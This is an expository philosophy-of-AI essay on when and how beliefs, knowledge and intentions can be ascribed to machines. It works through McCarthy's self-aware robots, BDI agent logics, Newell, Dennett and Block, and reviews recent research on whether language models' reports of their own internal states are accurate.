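Suppose the robot learns only that a certain room, four metres square, is not empty. The room has 1,600 squares of 10 centimetres each, and the robot has no reason to favour any of them, so it might give each square a probability of 1/1,600. If it treats the squares as independent, the probability that they are all empty is

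(1 − 1/1,600)^1,600 ≈ 0.37.

This map gives a 37% chance that the room is empty, although the robot has just learned that it isn't. The engineer could raise the numbers until this chance fell to 1%, but the map would then imply that between four and five squares were occupied on average, which the robot has no reason to believe. The sentence also applies to rooms that the robot has not yet mapped, which have no squares in the grid.

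### Can logic state everything that a machine represents?

Sentences may be able to describe any grid, although a grid cannot express some simple sentences. McDermott holds that logical notation can state the content of any mental representation, even if the brain does not or could not use that notation. In his view, maps, images, graphs and formulas differ mainly in their computational properties. For instance, a program could calculate the distance between two cities from any of them, though the speed and precision would differ.

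The claim holds for the delivery robot's grid, since a sentence can state the probability for each square. McDermott also observes that a map can occur as a term inside a logical language. The robot could then store a single sentence, GridNow(A), where A names the whole array. This would make the grid part of a logical database, but the robot would still need the same procedures to find a path through A, so it would rely less on logical inference than if it stored a sentence for each square.

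Before translating a machine's states into sentences, we need to know which physical patterns count as representations. McDermott calls this step decoding and argues that there may be no uniquely correct way to do it. He compares it to reading DNA, where genes can overlap, so the same stretch can yield different three-letter groups depending on where reading starts. Similarly, the bits 01110000 in the battery register could stand for the number 112, which means 11.2 volts if the register counts in tenths, or for the letter p in a common text code. We call them a voltage because the sensor sets them and the program compares them with 115. Two engineers who decoded the register differently would write different sentences about it, and they would have to examine more of the machine to resolve their disagreement.

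In practice, sentences can describe continuous quantities with little trouble, even though the mercury in a thermometer can stand at more different heights than a language with a finite alphabet has sentences. A machine responds only to differences that its sensors and circuits can detect, and we can state those as finely as we like.

McDermott does not extend his claim to everything a system takes for granted. He says the human visual system assumes that surfaces which could fit together into a connected object do belong to one. The psychologist Adelbert Ames exploited this by arranging widely separated surfaces so that viewers saw ordinary objects. McDermott thinks it would be absurd to suppose that this assumption is written down in the visual system. We can still state it in a sentence, as we can state the rules of arithmetic that a calculator follows, but then we have to decide which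 rule to state. Chandler discusses a network that follows Ohm's law, the equation relating voltage, current and resistance. A network that learns from a limited set of examples may follow the law only approximately. Ohm's law would then describe what the network is for, while the equation it actually computes would let us predict its mistakes.

McDermott's claim is plausible for information that a machine represents, once we have settled on a decoding. But it does not support Smith's hypothesis that an intelligent machine must contain roughly linguistic structures. A translation preserves the conditions under which the machine's information is accurate, but leaves out how much work the machine must do to use that information, which is what Kirsh wanted to measure. It can also make the machine seem to have abilities it lacks. A robot with only the grid cannot combine it with a new rule, just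 as it could not combine its battery reading with the rule about medicines.

The difference matters most when a machine has to react quickly. McDermott's example is a quarterback whose arm and legs adjust continuously to the receiver he is watching. McDermott doubts that formulas play any part in this control, but he thinks they could state whatever the quarterback's brain represents about the receiver. Similarly, an engineer could write the position and speed of a trolley rolling towards the delivery robot in logic. Even if her sentences were exactly right, she would still have to time the control loop to find out whether the robot could stop before it hit the trolley.

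## When a robot describes its own beliefs and intentions

A person who wants to know what the delivery robot intends can open its memory and read the subgoal stack. The robot can inspect the stack this way only if an engineer has programmed it to. Its control program takes the top entry, reach(Lift), and carries it out without producing a sentence about having that goal. An engineer could make the robot print "I am going to the lift" whenever a visitor asks where it is going, but it would then give the same answer on its way to the charger.

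### From a stack of goals to a sentence about them

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) asked what a robot would need to know about its own mental processes to work in the everyday world. He thought it would need to know a great deal, and that existing programs had only some components of this knowledge. In a later version of the paper, he defined conscious information as information that the robot can observe, and said that observing it gives the robot knowledge about it. McCarthy's corresponding rule for engineers, in his review of Penrose, was that a robot's information about its own beliefs should either take the form of sentences or "be observable in such a way as to give rise to sentences".

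For the delivery robot, an engineer could add a routine that reads the stack without removing anything and writes what it finds into the database. If the stack holds reach(Lift) above deliver(Parcel7,Room12), the routine adds two sentences:

Goal(I, Reach(Lift), s)

Goal(I, Deliver(Parcel7,Room12), s)

Here s is the present situation and I is the robot's name for itself. In the stack, reach(Lift) was an instruction, but in the new sentence Reach(Lift) names an action, which the robot can reason about without performing it. If the robot hears that the stairs are closed, it can infer that this doesn't matter, because it is going to take the lift. One reason McCarthy gave for observing intentions is that a robot can use them to dismiss some possibilities as irrelevant. The goals are still entries in a stack, and the control program works as before.

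McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, saw no need for a special mechanism of self-observation, since being aware of feeling hot is much like being aware that the room is hot. The same kind of routine could therefore read the battery register. Once the robot has a sentence stating that its battery is low, it can at last apply the rule against carrying medicines. McCarthy also wanted machines to have sentences about how reliable their self-observation is. A machine with a good sensor might know that it will notice whenever its battery is low:

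Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

A machine with a broken sensor might know that the general sentence inside the brackets is false. In that case, it shouldn't conclude that its battery is fine just because it hasn't noticed a problem, and it might visit the charger every few hours to be safe.

Explaining a belief also requires observation. Programs called reason maintenance systems record which conclusions depend on which premises, so they can withdraw ¬CanPass(Door3) when someone unlocks the door. But McCarthy pointed out that these systems don't keep the records as sentences they can reason with, and have no routine that observes the records and produces such sentences. Such a system revises its beliefs correctly but can't use its reasons for them as premises.

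It is harder for a robot to establish that it does not know something, such as a telephone number. To prove that no number follows from its sentences, it would have to prove that those sentences are consistent, since everything follows from an inconsistent set. Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy avoided this problem by having the robot prove only that, if its theory is consistent, the number does not follow from it.

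*Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness* (Schubert, 2005) proposed a simpler method, in which the robot runs its own question-answering routine on a sentence and concludes that it knows the sentence if the answer is yes and that it doesn't if the answer is no. Asked whether 76,543 is prime, the robot can reply that it doesn't immediately know, think for a while, and then report that it now knows it is. This method bases the robot's account of its knowledge on what it can retrieve, and avoids logical omniscience. However, "I don't know" may stop being true as soon as the robot starts thinking about the question.

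McCarthy wanted a single notation to serve both as the robot's internal language and as the language in which people and other systems describe it. His general definition of belief, as a rule that assigns sentences to states, does not require a single notation. But he thought that a description in terms of neural or automaton states could not express what a robot knows about its situation. Doyle had gone further in his 1980 thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*. His program was to represent all its beliefs, desires and intentions as descriptions of itself in one language, which would leave no separate stack of goals to translate.

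### What would make "I intend to" true

McCarthy's 2004 notes include a formula that connects intentions with actions. The example concerns a man called Pat, and the symbol ∧ means "and":

¬Ab17(Pat,x,s) ∧ Intends(Pat,Does(Pat,x),s) → (∃s′ > s) Occurs(Does(Pat,x),s′)

If Pat intends in situation s to do x, and nothing is abnormal, then Pat does x in some later situation s′. (The printed formula ends in s, which must be a slip.) The abnormality, written Ab17, covers anything that might stop Pat, including a change of mind, and its number distinguishes it from the abnormalities in other rules. A nonmonotonic reasoner can assume that nothing is abnormal until it learns otherwise. A robot that intends to reach the lift will therefore predict that it will get there, and withdraw the prediction when it hears that the corridor has flooded.

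The formula gives the consequences of an intention but doesn't define one. We could say that the delivery robot intends to reach the roof, and explain its failure to go there by calling every day abnormal. To prevent this, we need to specify what state the machine must be in to have an intention. For this robot, a reasonable condition is that "I intend to reach the lift" is true when reach(Lift) is on the stack that the control program executes.

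An engineer can test whether the robot's statements about itself depend on the state that controls its movement. If she replaces the stored intention reach(Lift) with reach(Charger), both the robot's route and its description of its intention should change. If only the route changes, the description comes from somewhere else, perhaps a fixed reply. If editing some other list changes the description but not the route, the description comes from a list that does not control the wheels.

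Even a correct reading of the stack can leave out part of an intention. McCarthy's notes describe a man who intends to walk home but would accept a ride if someone offered one. A stack entry for walking home would look the same whether or not he would accept the ride. The exception might be elsewhere in the program or implicit in how the program handles interruptions, and a routine that reads only the stack will miss it. McCarthy advised researchers not to treat intentions and goals as the same thing at the outset, since they could always merge the two later.

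### Belief-desire-intention agents

Engineers have built many belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose designs center on explicit records of beliefs, goals and intentions. The main idea came from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is a commitment that limits what an agent goes on to consider. At about the same time, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed the Procedural Reasoning System, a BDI program that researchers used to diagnose faults on the space shuttle.

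*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions in a logic of possible worlds. Each world is a tree in which time branches wherever events could turn out differently. At every moment, the logic assigns the agent three sets of worlds: those compatible with its beliefs, with its goals and with its intentions. The agent intends p if p is true in all its intention worlds. Suppose a robot intends to cross the lobby and believes that crossing it always turns on the lights. Because the sets are separate, the lights may stay off in some of its intention worlds, so the robot need not intend to turn them on.

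One of Rao and Georgeff's axioms resembles McCarthy's formula:

INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

Under one of Rao and Georgeff's axioms, an agent that intends a basic action e does e. The axiom has no exception for abnormal cases, but it applies only to basic actions, and "does" includes attempts that fail. Rao and Georgeff also described several degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, whereas a single-minded agent also drops it once it believes that success is impossible.

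The programs look very different from the logic, as Rao and Georgeff acknowledged in *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995).

| | In the logic | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A set of possible worlds | A list of simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if" |
| Available courses of action | Branches in the trees of time | A library of plans written by the programmer |
| Intentions | Another set of possible worlds | Stacks of partly completed plans |
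| Consequences of an intention | Everything that logically follows from it | The subgoals that the program has so far added to the stack |

In the logic, a robot that intends to reach the lift also intends to either reach the lift or whistle, but no intention stack contains such an entry. The logic might still be a good specification, just as arithmetic is a good specification for a calculator that stores no axioms. But an engineer would then need a way to check a program against it.

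In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000), Michael Wooldridge called a logic computationally grounded if we can read its models as possible runs of a program. Logics of knowledge as correlation pass this test, because the program's own states determine which worlds are compatible with its information. He complained that for BDI logics, nobody had said how to get from a given program to its sets of belief, goal and intention worlds. Two engineers could therefore examine the same stack, write down different sets and have no agreed way to tell which was wrong.

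Rao (1996) had already tried starting from the program instead. His language AgentSpeak(L) is a simplified version of the notation in which programmers wrote plans for existing BDI systems. A plan for the delivery robot might be:

+!delivered(P,R) : not battery_low ← !at(lift); !at(R); drop(P).

When the robot acquires the goal of delivering parcel P to room R and has no record of a low battery, it should get to the lift, get to R, and then put the parcel down. Rao specified exactly how the interpreter chooses plans and changes the stacks. He proposed treating this as the agent's execution model and ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to the agent from outside.

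Rafael Bordini and Álvaro Moreira (2004) turned this proposal into definitions in *Proving BDI Properties of Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*. Roughly, an agent intends a goal if that goal triggered one of the plans now on its stacks. They could then work out which principles of rational intention proposed by philosophers and logicians are true of AgentSpeak agents. These definitions specify exactly what makes "I intend to reach the lift" true, and they remove the unwanted intention to reach the lift or whistle.

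Suppose a robot is said to intend only the goals that have triggered plans. While it is on its way to the lift, at(lift) and delivered(parcel7,room12) have both triggered plans, but at(room12) is only a later step in a plan. By this definition, the robot does not yet intend to get to room 12, although a visitor who asked would expect it to say that it does. An engineer can widen the definition to include the remaining steps of each plan, but she would be adjusting it to fit what people mean by "intend", since the program runs the same way under either definition.

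Other researchers kept the possible worlds and tied them to computation. Wooldridge and Alessio Lomuscio (2001) developed a logic that distinguishes what the environment makes visible to an agent, what the agent perceives and what it knows. A trolley may be visible, but the robot does not perceive it if its camera discards that part of the image, and does not know about it later if it never updates its memory. Each notion corresponds to a definite function in their model of the system, but the logic does not cover intentions. Kaile Su and colleagues (2005) included intentions, representing them, along with beliefs and desires, as sets of runs of a program. Their formulas are about computations, as Wooldridge wanted, although someone still has to specify which runs count as intended.

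### Ascribing knowledge to another machine

A robot that works with others has to describe their knowledge as well as its own. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives the example of a trip-planning program, which has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers, and perhaps a passive kind of knowledge to books.

Suppose the program believes that reservation computers know which flights have free seats, and that anyone who knows the answer to a question and is willing to give it will do so when asked. It can infer that it should ask a reservation computer about seats to Boston. The second belief also applies to a human travel agent. Neither belief specifies whether the information is stored in sentences, database tables or neurons, and the plan works in each case. The willingness condition is necessary because, as McCarthy noted, we may want to say that a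 machine could provide a reservation and knows that someone wants one, but won't provide it.

The program must put its question in a form the other machine accepts and interpret the reply. McCarthy observed that the better a program is at interpreting what others tell it, the less it has to know about how they represent information internally. A program that understands English can ask anybody without knowing what type of record they use, but a program that can read only one type must know that a particular airline uses it.

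The form of the answer still matters. Schubert considers a system that stores has-phone-number(Bill, THE-EASIEST-PHONE-NUMBER). The sentence may be true and does in a sense identify Bill's number, but nobody can use it to dial him. A program that ascribed knowledge of the number to the system on this basis would get a useless reply. Schubert therefore requires that the system know a sentence containing the actual sequence of digits.

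Predicting what another machine will infer is also harder than asking it a question. In Schubert's approach, an agent simulates the other by running its own reasoning on the beliefs it ascribes to it. He restricts this to "like-minded" agents. The trip planner could safely predict that a copy of itself, given the same timetable, would infer that a connection was too short. A reservation computer that only looks up seats might sell the ticket anyway. To avoid wrongly predicting that the computer would catch the problem, the planner needs to know something about what inferences the computer makes, but not how it stores its timetable.

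### A language model's account of its own addition

The engineer who builds a McCarthy-style robot writes the routine that turns its states into sentences about itself. Nobody writes such a routine for a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Its training text includes many people's descriptions of how they think, so it can produce a plausible description of its own thinking whether or not it has access to that thinking.

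In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway through the network estimated the answer as near 92. Another used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two pathways produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

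The description of the school method is correct as arithmetic and wrong only as an account of what the network did, since the researchers found no step in which it carried a 1. Their tracing relied on a simplified substitute for the network and could have missed part of the computation, but they also tested the main pathways by suppressing them and observing the effect on the output. Nothing in training requires the model's explanation of addition to match how it adds. The researchers explained the mismatch by the way the model learns each skill. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learns to add through a separate process of adjusting its weights.

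We can still ascribe to the model the belief that 36 plus 59 is 95, and predict its answer when someone asks for the total. But we would go wrong if we used its explanation, that it carried the 1, to predict its errors. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A network might also get 85 if its estimate of the total's size is slightly off, but we couldn't cause that error by disabling a carrying step, because the network doesn't have one.

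### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The addition study shows that a model's self-description can be wrong, but not that it is always unconnected to the model's internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) looked for a connection by changing an internal state and checking whether the self-description changed with it, roughly as the engineer did with the robot's stack.

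A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations in one layer when the model read "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. The difference, a vector v, represents the concept of bread. He then added a multiple of v to the model's activations h in a new conversation:

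h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. In that conversation, he explained to the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases in which the model starts talking about bread, reads its own words and infers that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 concepts when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard models never reported one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions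 whose correct answer was "no".

The ability depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Even in successful trials, he could verify only that the model had detected something and named it correctly. The model may have invented its further remarks, such as that a thought felt like an intrusion.

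In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the original sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread only after the reply, did not have the same effect. The model's claim that it meant to say the word therefore depended partly on a specific earlier state of the network, as the robot's "I intend to reach the lift" depends on its stack, but the claim was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

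### Does the model notice the concept or only that something is odd?

Researchers soon repeated the main experiment on models whose weights are public. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs that a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen detected concepts injected only while it processed the first turn of the conversation. The signs were clearer in the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers than in the answers it gave. Those probabilities carried up to 1.66 of the about 3.17 bits of information needed to identify perfectly which of nine concepts the researchers had injected.

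Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested much larger Qwen and Llama models by injecting 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither reported one in the control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Both were much worse at naming the concept, with best rates of 13.9% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected.

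Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then guess. As evidence, they made the model output the injected word, such as "Bread", instead of "Ok" before the question. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4. They also objected that the design of *Latent Introspection* cannot clearly distinguish a model that recognises a concept from one that the injection has only made more likely to output the word.

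Some of their own controls make even detection look doubtful. In many layers, an injection made the models as likely to say that *another* model had received one as to say that they had. Even in a layer where this problem was small, Qwen said in 29% of trials at one injection strength that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes less often to these control questions than to the question about its own injected thoughts, so some sensitivity to the injection remains after allowing for its tendency to agree. But a "no" is weak evidence that nothing was injected. If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and Qwen detects 53.9% of the injections with no false alarms, there is still a 32% chance of an injection when it reports none.

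Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what the models detect when they answer correctly. "Someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials in Lindsey's experiment. They therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The team could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used, so those might do better.

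Similar doubts apply to experiments in which models appear to report on their beliefs. In one, other researchers measured how far a model relied on a fact it had learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. They sorted the measurements into three classes and asked the model to predict the class from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task, using only the model's initial encodings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier predicted the classes at least as well as the models did; in one comparison, its accuracy was 57% and Gemma's was 48%. A model could therefore have predicted the classes without using any information about its own beliefs.

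Singh and colleagues compare introspection to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. McCarthy made the same distinction when he asked for a stack that the robot could observe as well as obey. Singh and colleagues point out that accurate reports are not enough to show that a system is reflective. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever their overall size exceeded a threshold, and it would often be right.

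Training can improve the reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection depends more on the later training that turns a model into an assistant than on its initial training on text. The paper cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training enabled models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and to name 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in that training, without false alarms. Singh and colleagues left such models out of their tests because the extra training may create a mechanism for this one task. Such a mechanism might be good enough for an engineer who wants a machine to give true reports about a particular state, and McCarthy never expected his robots to discover their goal stacks unaided.

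## Is a useful ascription enough?

An engineer who uses an ascription to predict a machine's behaviour may not care which internal state lies behind it. Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and hold that predictive success is enough to make the ascription true. On this view, the delivery robot believes that Door 3 is locked if saying so predicts and explains its behaviour well enough.

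### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers can describe one computer as a set of circuits, as logic gates or as a program that manipulates symbols, and a programmer can usually ignore the voltages. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called the program's level the symbol level. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), he proposed another level above it, at which a system is simply an agent with a body, some goals and some knowledge. One law, the principle of rationality, governs such an agent. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

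Newell used the law to define knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel to the storeroom, and can go through Door 3 or along the back corridor. If we ascribe to it the knowledge that Door 3 is locked and the corridor is clear, the principle implies that it will take the corridor. We don't need to mention databases, maps or weights to predict this. Those belong to the symbol level, where a representation combines knowledge with a way of accessing it.

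No physical part of the agent is its knowledge. Newell illustrated this with a chess position. A good player might act on the answers to questions such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were lost. An observer who does not know how the player thinks cannot say where the list of such questions ends. A table of everything the player knows would have to be infinite, but the player has a finite symbol system that works out answers as it needs them.

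Newell concluded that logic is the right tool for analysing what an agent knows, and that whether the agent reasons in logic is a separate question. He once suggested to McCarthy in public that logic was for analysing knowledge and not for reasoning by intelligent agents, and McCarthy "denied it flat out". Both men thought we could ascribe knowledge to a machine without assuming it stored sentences, but they disagreed about what engineers should build.

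At the knowledge level, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Newell accepted this because he regarded the level as an approximation. We can use it to predict that people will find their way to their own bedrooms, but it is a poor guide to whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. Sometimes it yields no prediction at all. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a woman her lover would have to marry, and she signals to him which door to open. Even with a complete list of her knowledge and goals, we could not predict which door she would choose, because her goals conflict.

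### Dennett's intentional stance

Newell thought he and Daniel Dennett were describing the same class of systems, though Newell regarded the knowledge level as a real level of the machine and Dennett wrote of a stance an observer adopts. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three such stances. From the physical stance, we predict a thing's behavior from its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what serves those wants.

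Dennett's first rule was to ascribe to a system belief in every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light. He held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from such ascriptions is a believer in the fullest sense.

It matters that the strategy must support many predictions, because it sometimes works in unlikely cases. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. This description helped explain how to protect a water pump, but it supports very few other predictions.

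Dennett also warned that words can make a belief or desire look more precise than it is. He imagined a customer who orders some baked beans and is then asked how many. The customer would have to name a number, although he had never wanted any particular number. Likewise, the precision of the sentence "Door 3 is locked" is not evidence that anything in the robot is equally precise.

### How short a description has to be

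In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs can depend on a stance without being convenient fictions. He drew on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett proposed that data contain a real pattern whenever some description of them is shorter than a full listing, even if nobody has found that description.

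Suppose the delivery robot comes to Door 3 a thousand times in a year. The door is locked about half the time, in no simple order, and a lamp shows red when it is locked. We write 1 whenever the robot turns back and 0 whenever it tries the door, so the full record takes 1,000 bits. A shorter description is "When the lamp is red, the robot believes the door is locked, and it doesn't try doors it believes are locked." Suppose this description takes 100 bits and we already have a record of the lamp.

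If the robot departs from the description 10 times, we can list the exceptions. Identifying one occasion in a thousand takes 10 bits, so the total is 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 bits. With 100 exceptions, the same method takes 1,100 bits, which is worse than the full record. But a more efficient code for the exceptions needs only about 1,000 × H(e) bits, where e is the error rate and

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

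| Errors in 1,000 cases | Description plus a list of exceptions | Description plus an efficient code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 bits | 181 bits |
| 100 | 1,100 bits | 569 bits |
| 250 | 2,600 bits | 911 bits |
| 500 | 5,100 bits | 1,100 bits |

With the efficient code, the description saves space until the robot departs from it in almost 32% of cases. We can also leave out the exceptions and accept some wrong predictions, as engineers do when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. The savings can be enormous, as with the chess computer that Dennett imagined built in Conway's Life, which might occupy ten trillion cells. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could often predict its next move by looking for a good one.

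The example also shows that compressing the records is not enough to establish a belief. "It turns back when the lamp is red" is shorter than our description, makes the same predictions and does not mention belief. The ascription becomes worthwhile when it covers other records too. Perhaps the robot also takes a detour, warns other robots and asks the caretaker for help, whether it learned about the lock from the lamp or by radio. A description without beliefs would then need a separate rule for each combination of source and response.

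### From useful to true

We can now set out the argument that usefulness is enough:

1. The ascription describes the machine's behaviour much more briefly than a full record would, with a tolerable number of errors.
2. A description that does this captures a real pattern in the behaviour.
3. Having a belief consists in behaving according to such a pattern.
4. So the machine has the belief.

We can check whether an ascription is brief and accurate by keeping records, though the records cover only the conditions in which we kept them. Chaitin's idea gives "real pattern" a clear meaning. But a real pattern in behaviour need not have a matching structure in the mechanism that produces it, as Dennett showed with two sets of pictures. For one set, a program printed rows of ten black dots followed by ten white dots and then added noise. For the other, dots were scattered around five centres, and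 a procedure repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots and gave them all the majority colour. This produced similar black bars, although no instruction specified where a bar should begin or end.

Jerry Fodor thought that the pattern we describe as belief must come from sentence-like structures in the brain, as the first set of bars came from an explicit rule. Dennett thought that it could emerge from many small processes, as the second set did. He noted that the second method more often puts an edge one dot out of place, so we can tell the pictures apart, but he thought it could be rational to ignore the difference. That is rational if we only want to describe the bars, but it would be a mistake if we wanted to know what would happen when someone altered the program.

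The argument therefore depends on whether having a belief consists in behaving in a certain way.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block pointed out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s picked out words such as "father" and returned stock replies, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considered a stricter standard that involves no judge, under which the machine must be able to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

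Block then described a machine that meets this standard for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in that time. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the next remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. Its replies always make sense, but it only matches and copies lines. He concluded that it has no intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason.

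If Block is right, a useful ascription can be false. We could predict the machine's replies by ascribing beliefs to it, and the ascriptions would be far shorter than its list, so the pattern is real by Dennett's standard.

Block claimed only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour do not amount to intelligence. He did not require a machine to think as people do. He imagined Martians who behave just like us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also did not require a particular internal language. A machine might be designed to draw inferences directly from English sentences, or to translate them into a logical notation first.

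Nobody could build the machine. If a visitor can choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the list needs at least 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. The definition still fails, because a definition of belief should also give the right answer for imaginary machines. But a real machine that responds sensibly across such a range can't be storing every reply separately, so its behaviour is strong evidence that it combines information in some way. The evidence is much weaker for a machine with a narrow job, because a small table is easy to build.

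*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of how it produces that behaviour. For example, a list compiled last year cannot reliably answer a question about this morning's weather. The programmers could fix that by listing every possible sequence of camera images as well as remarks, but the machine would still make no inferences. Dennett's followers could instead accept that the machine has beliefs, but "belief" in that sense would not tell us whether the machine ever uses one piece of information to produce two different replies.

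### Rival ascriptions and solved cryptograms

Even if every useful ascription were true, two incompatible ascriptions might be equally useful. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings. He argued that two translation manuals could fit all the evidence and still disagree. Donald Davidson extended the problem to belief, because an interpreter has to work out what someone's words mean and what she believes at the same time. He thought interpreters could make progress only by assuming that her beliefs are mostly consistent and true. He compared any remaining differences between interpretations to those between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are two ways of stating the same facts.

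David Lewis asked what settles the beliefs, desires and meanings of the words of a man called Karl, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis expected that the right constraints would leave no serious rival to the correct solution. If two solutions fit the known constraints perfectly, Lewis would conclude that a constraint was missing.

Dennett thought that the rivals could disagree about more than units. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, with different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Suppose each makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about her and gets 50 wrong, but only 10 of those mistakes are shared. Both are 95% accurate, yet they disagree in 80 cases, because each is wrong 40 times when the other is right. If nothing shows in advance who will be right, neither can improve by borrowing from the other. Dennett held that in such a case there need not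 be a deeper fact that makes one account correct.

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* answers with an analogy to codebreaking. McCarthy observed that we never prove that a cryptogram has only one solution, but we almost never find a second one unless the text is very short. He added that if radically different ascriptions often worked equally well, we would notice ambiguities we could not resolve in what our acquaintances believe.

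Claude Shannon's information theory shows how much text a codebreaker needs. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. A letter could carry 4.7 bits of information, but in English it carries only about 1.5, so each letter of the message supplies roughly 3.2 bits for rejecting wrong keys. After n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still produce plausible English is about

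2^(88 − 3.2n).

With 10 letters, there are 2⁵⁶ wrong keys. The number falls to one at about 28 letters, and with 40 letters a second solution is extremely unlikely.

McCarthy's reply works well for a machine that does many different things, provided the ascription is simple and has to explain them all. It is stronger if we can also inspect the machine's internal state, because his criteria require a belief predicate to account for changes in that state too. Those changes help rule out wrong ascriptions, just as a longer cryptogram helps a codebreaker rule out wrong solutions. A thermostat provides very little evidence of either kind, so we should expect more than one predicate to fit it, and McCarthy found two reasonable ones.

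A long ciphertext does not help identify the message if the key can be equally long. In a one-time pad, the key has a separate random entry for each letter, so every message of the right length has a key that produces it from the ciphertext. Similarly, someone who may add a new goal or false belief to explain each awkward observation can ascribe almost anything. McCarthy's preference for economical predicates limits this freedom. Millhouse (2021) proposed a related criterion, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of the system as having it.

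Beliefs can also trade off against desires. Suppose that trying Door 3 costs the robot 1 minute if it is locked and saves 3 minutes if it is not, compared with a detour. If the robot gives an 80% chance to its being locked, the expected saving is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2,

so it takes the detour. But we could also say that it gives the lock a 50% chance, and that it values the loss at 1.6 and the saving at 1.2:

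0.5 × (−1.6) + 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.2.

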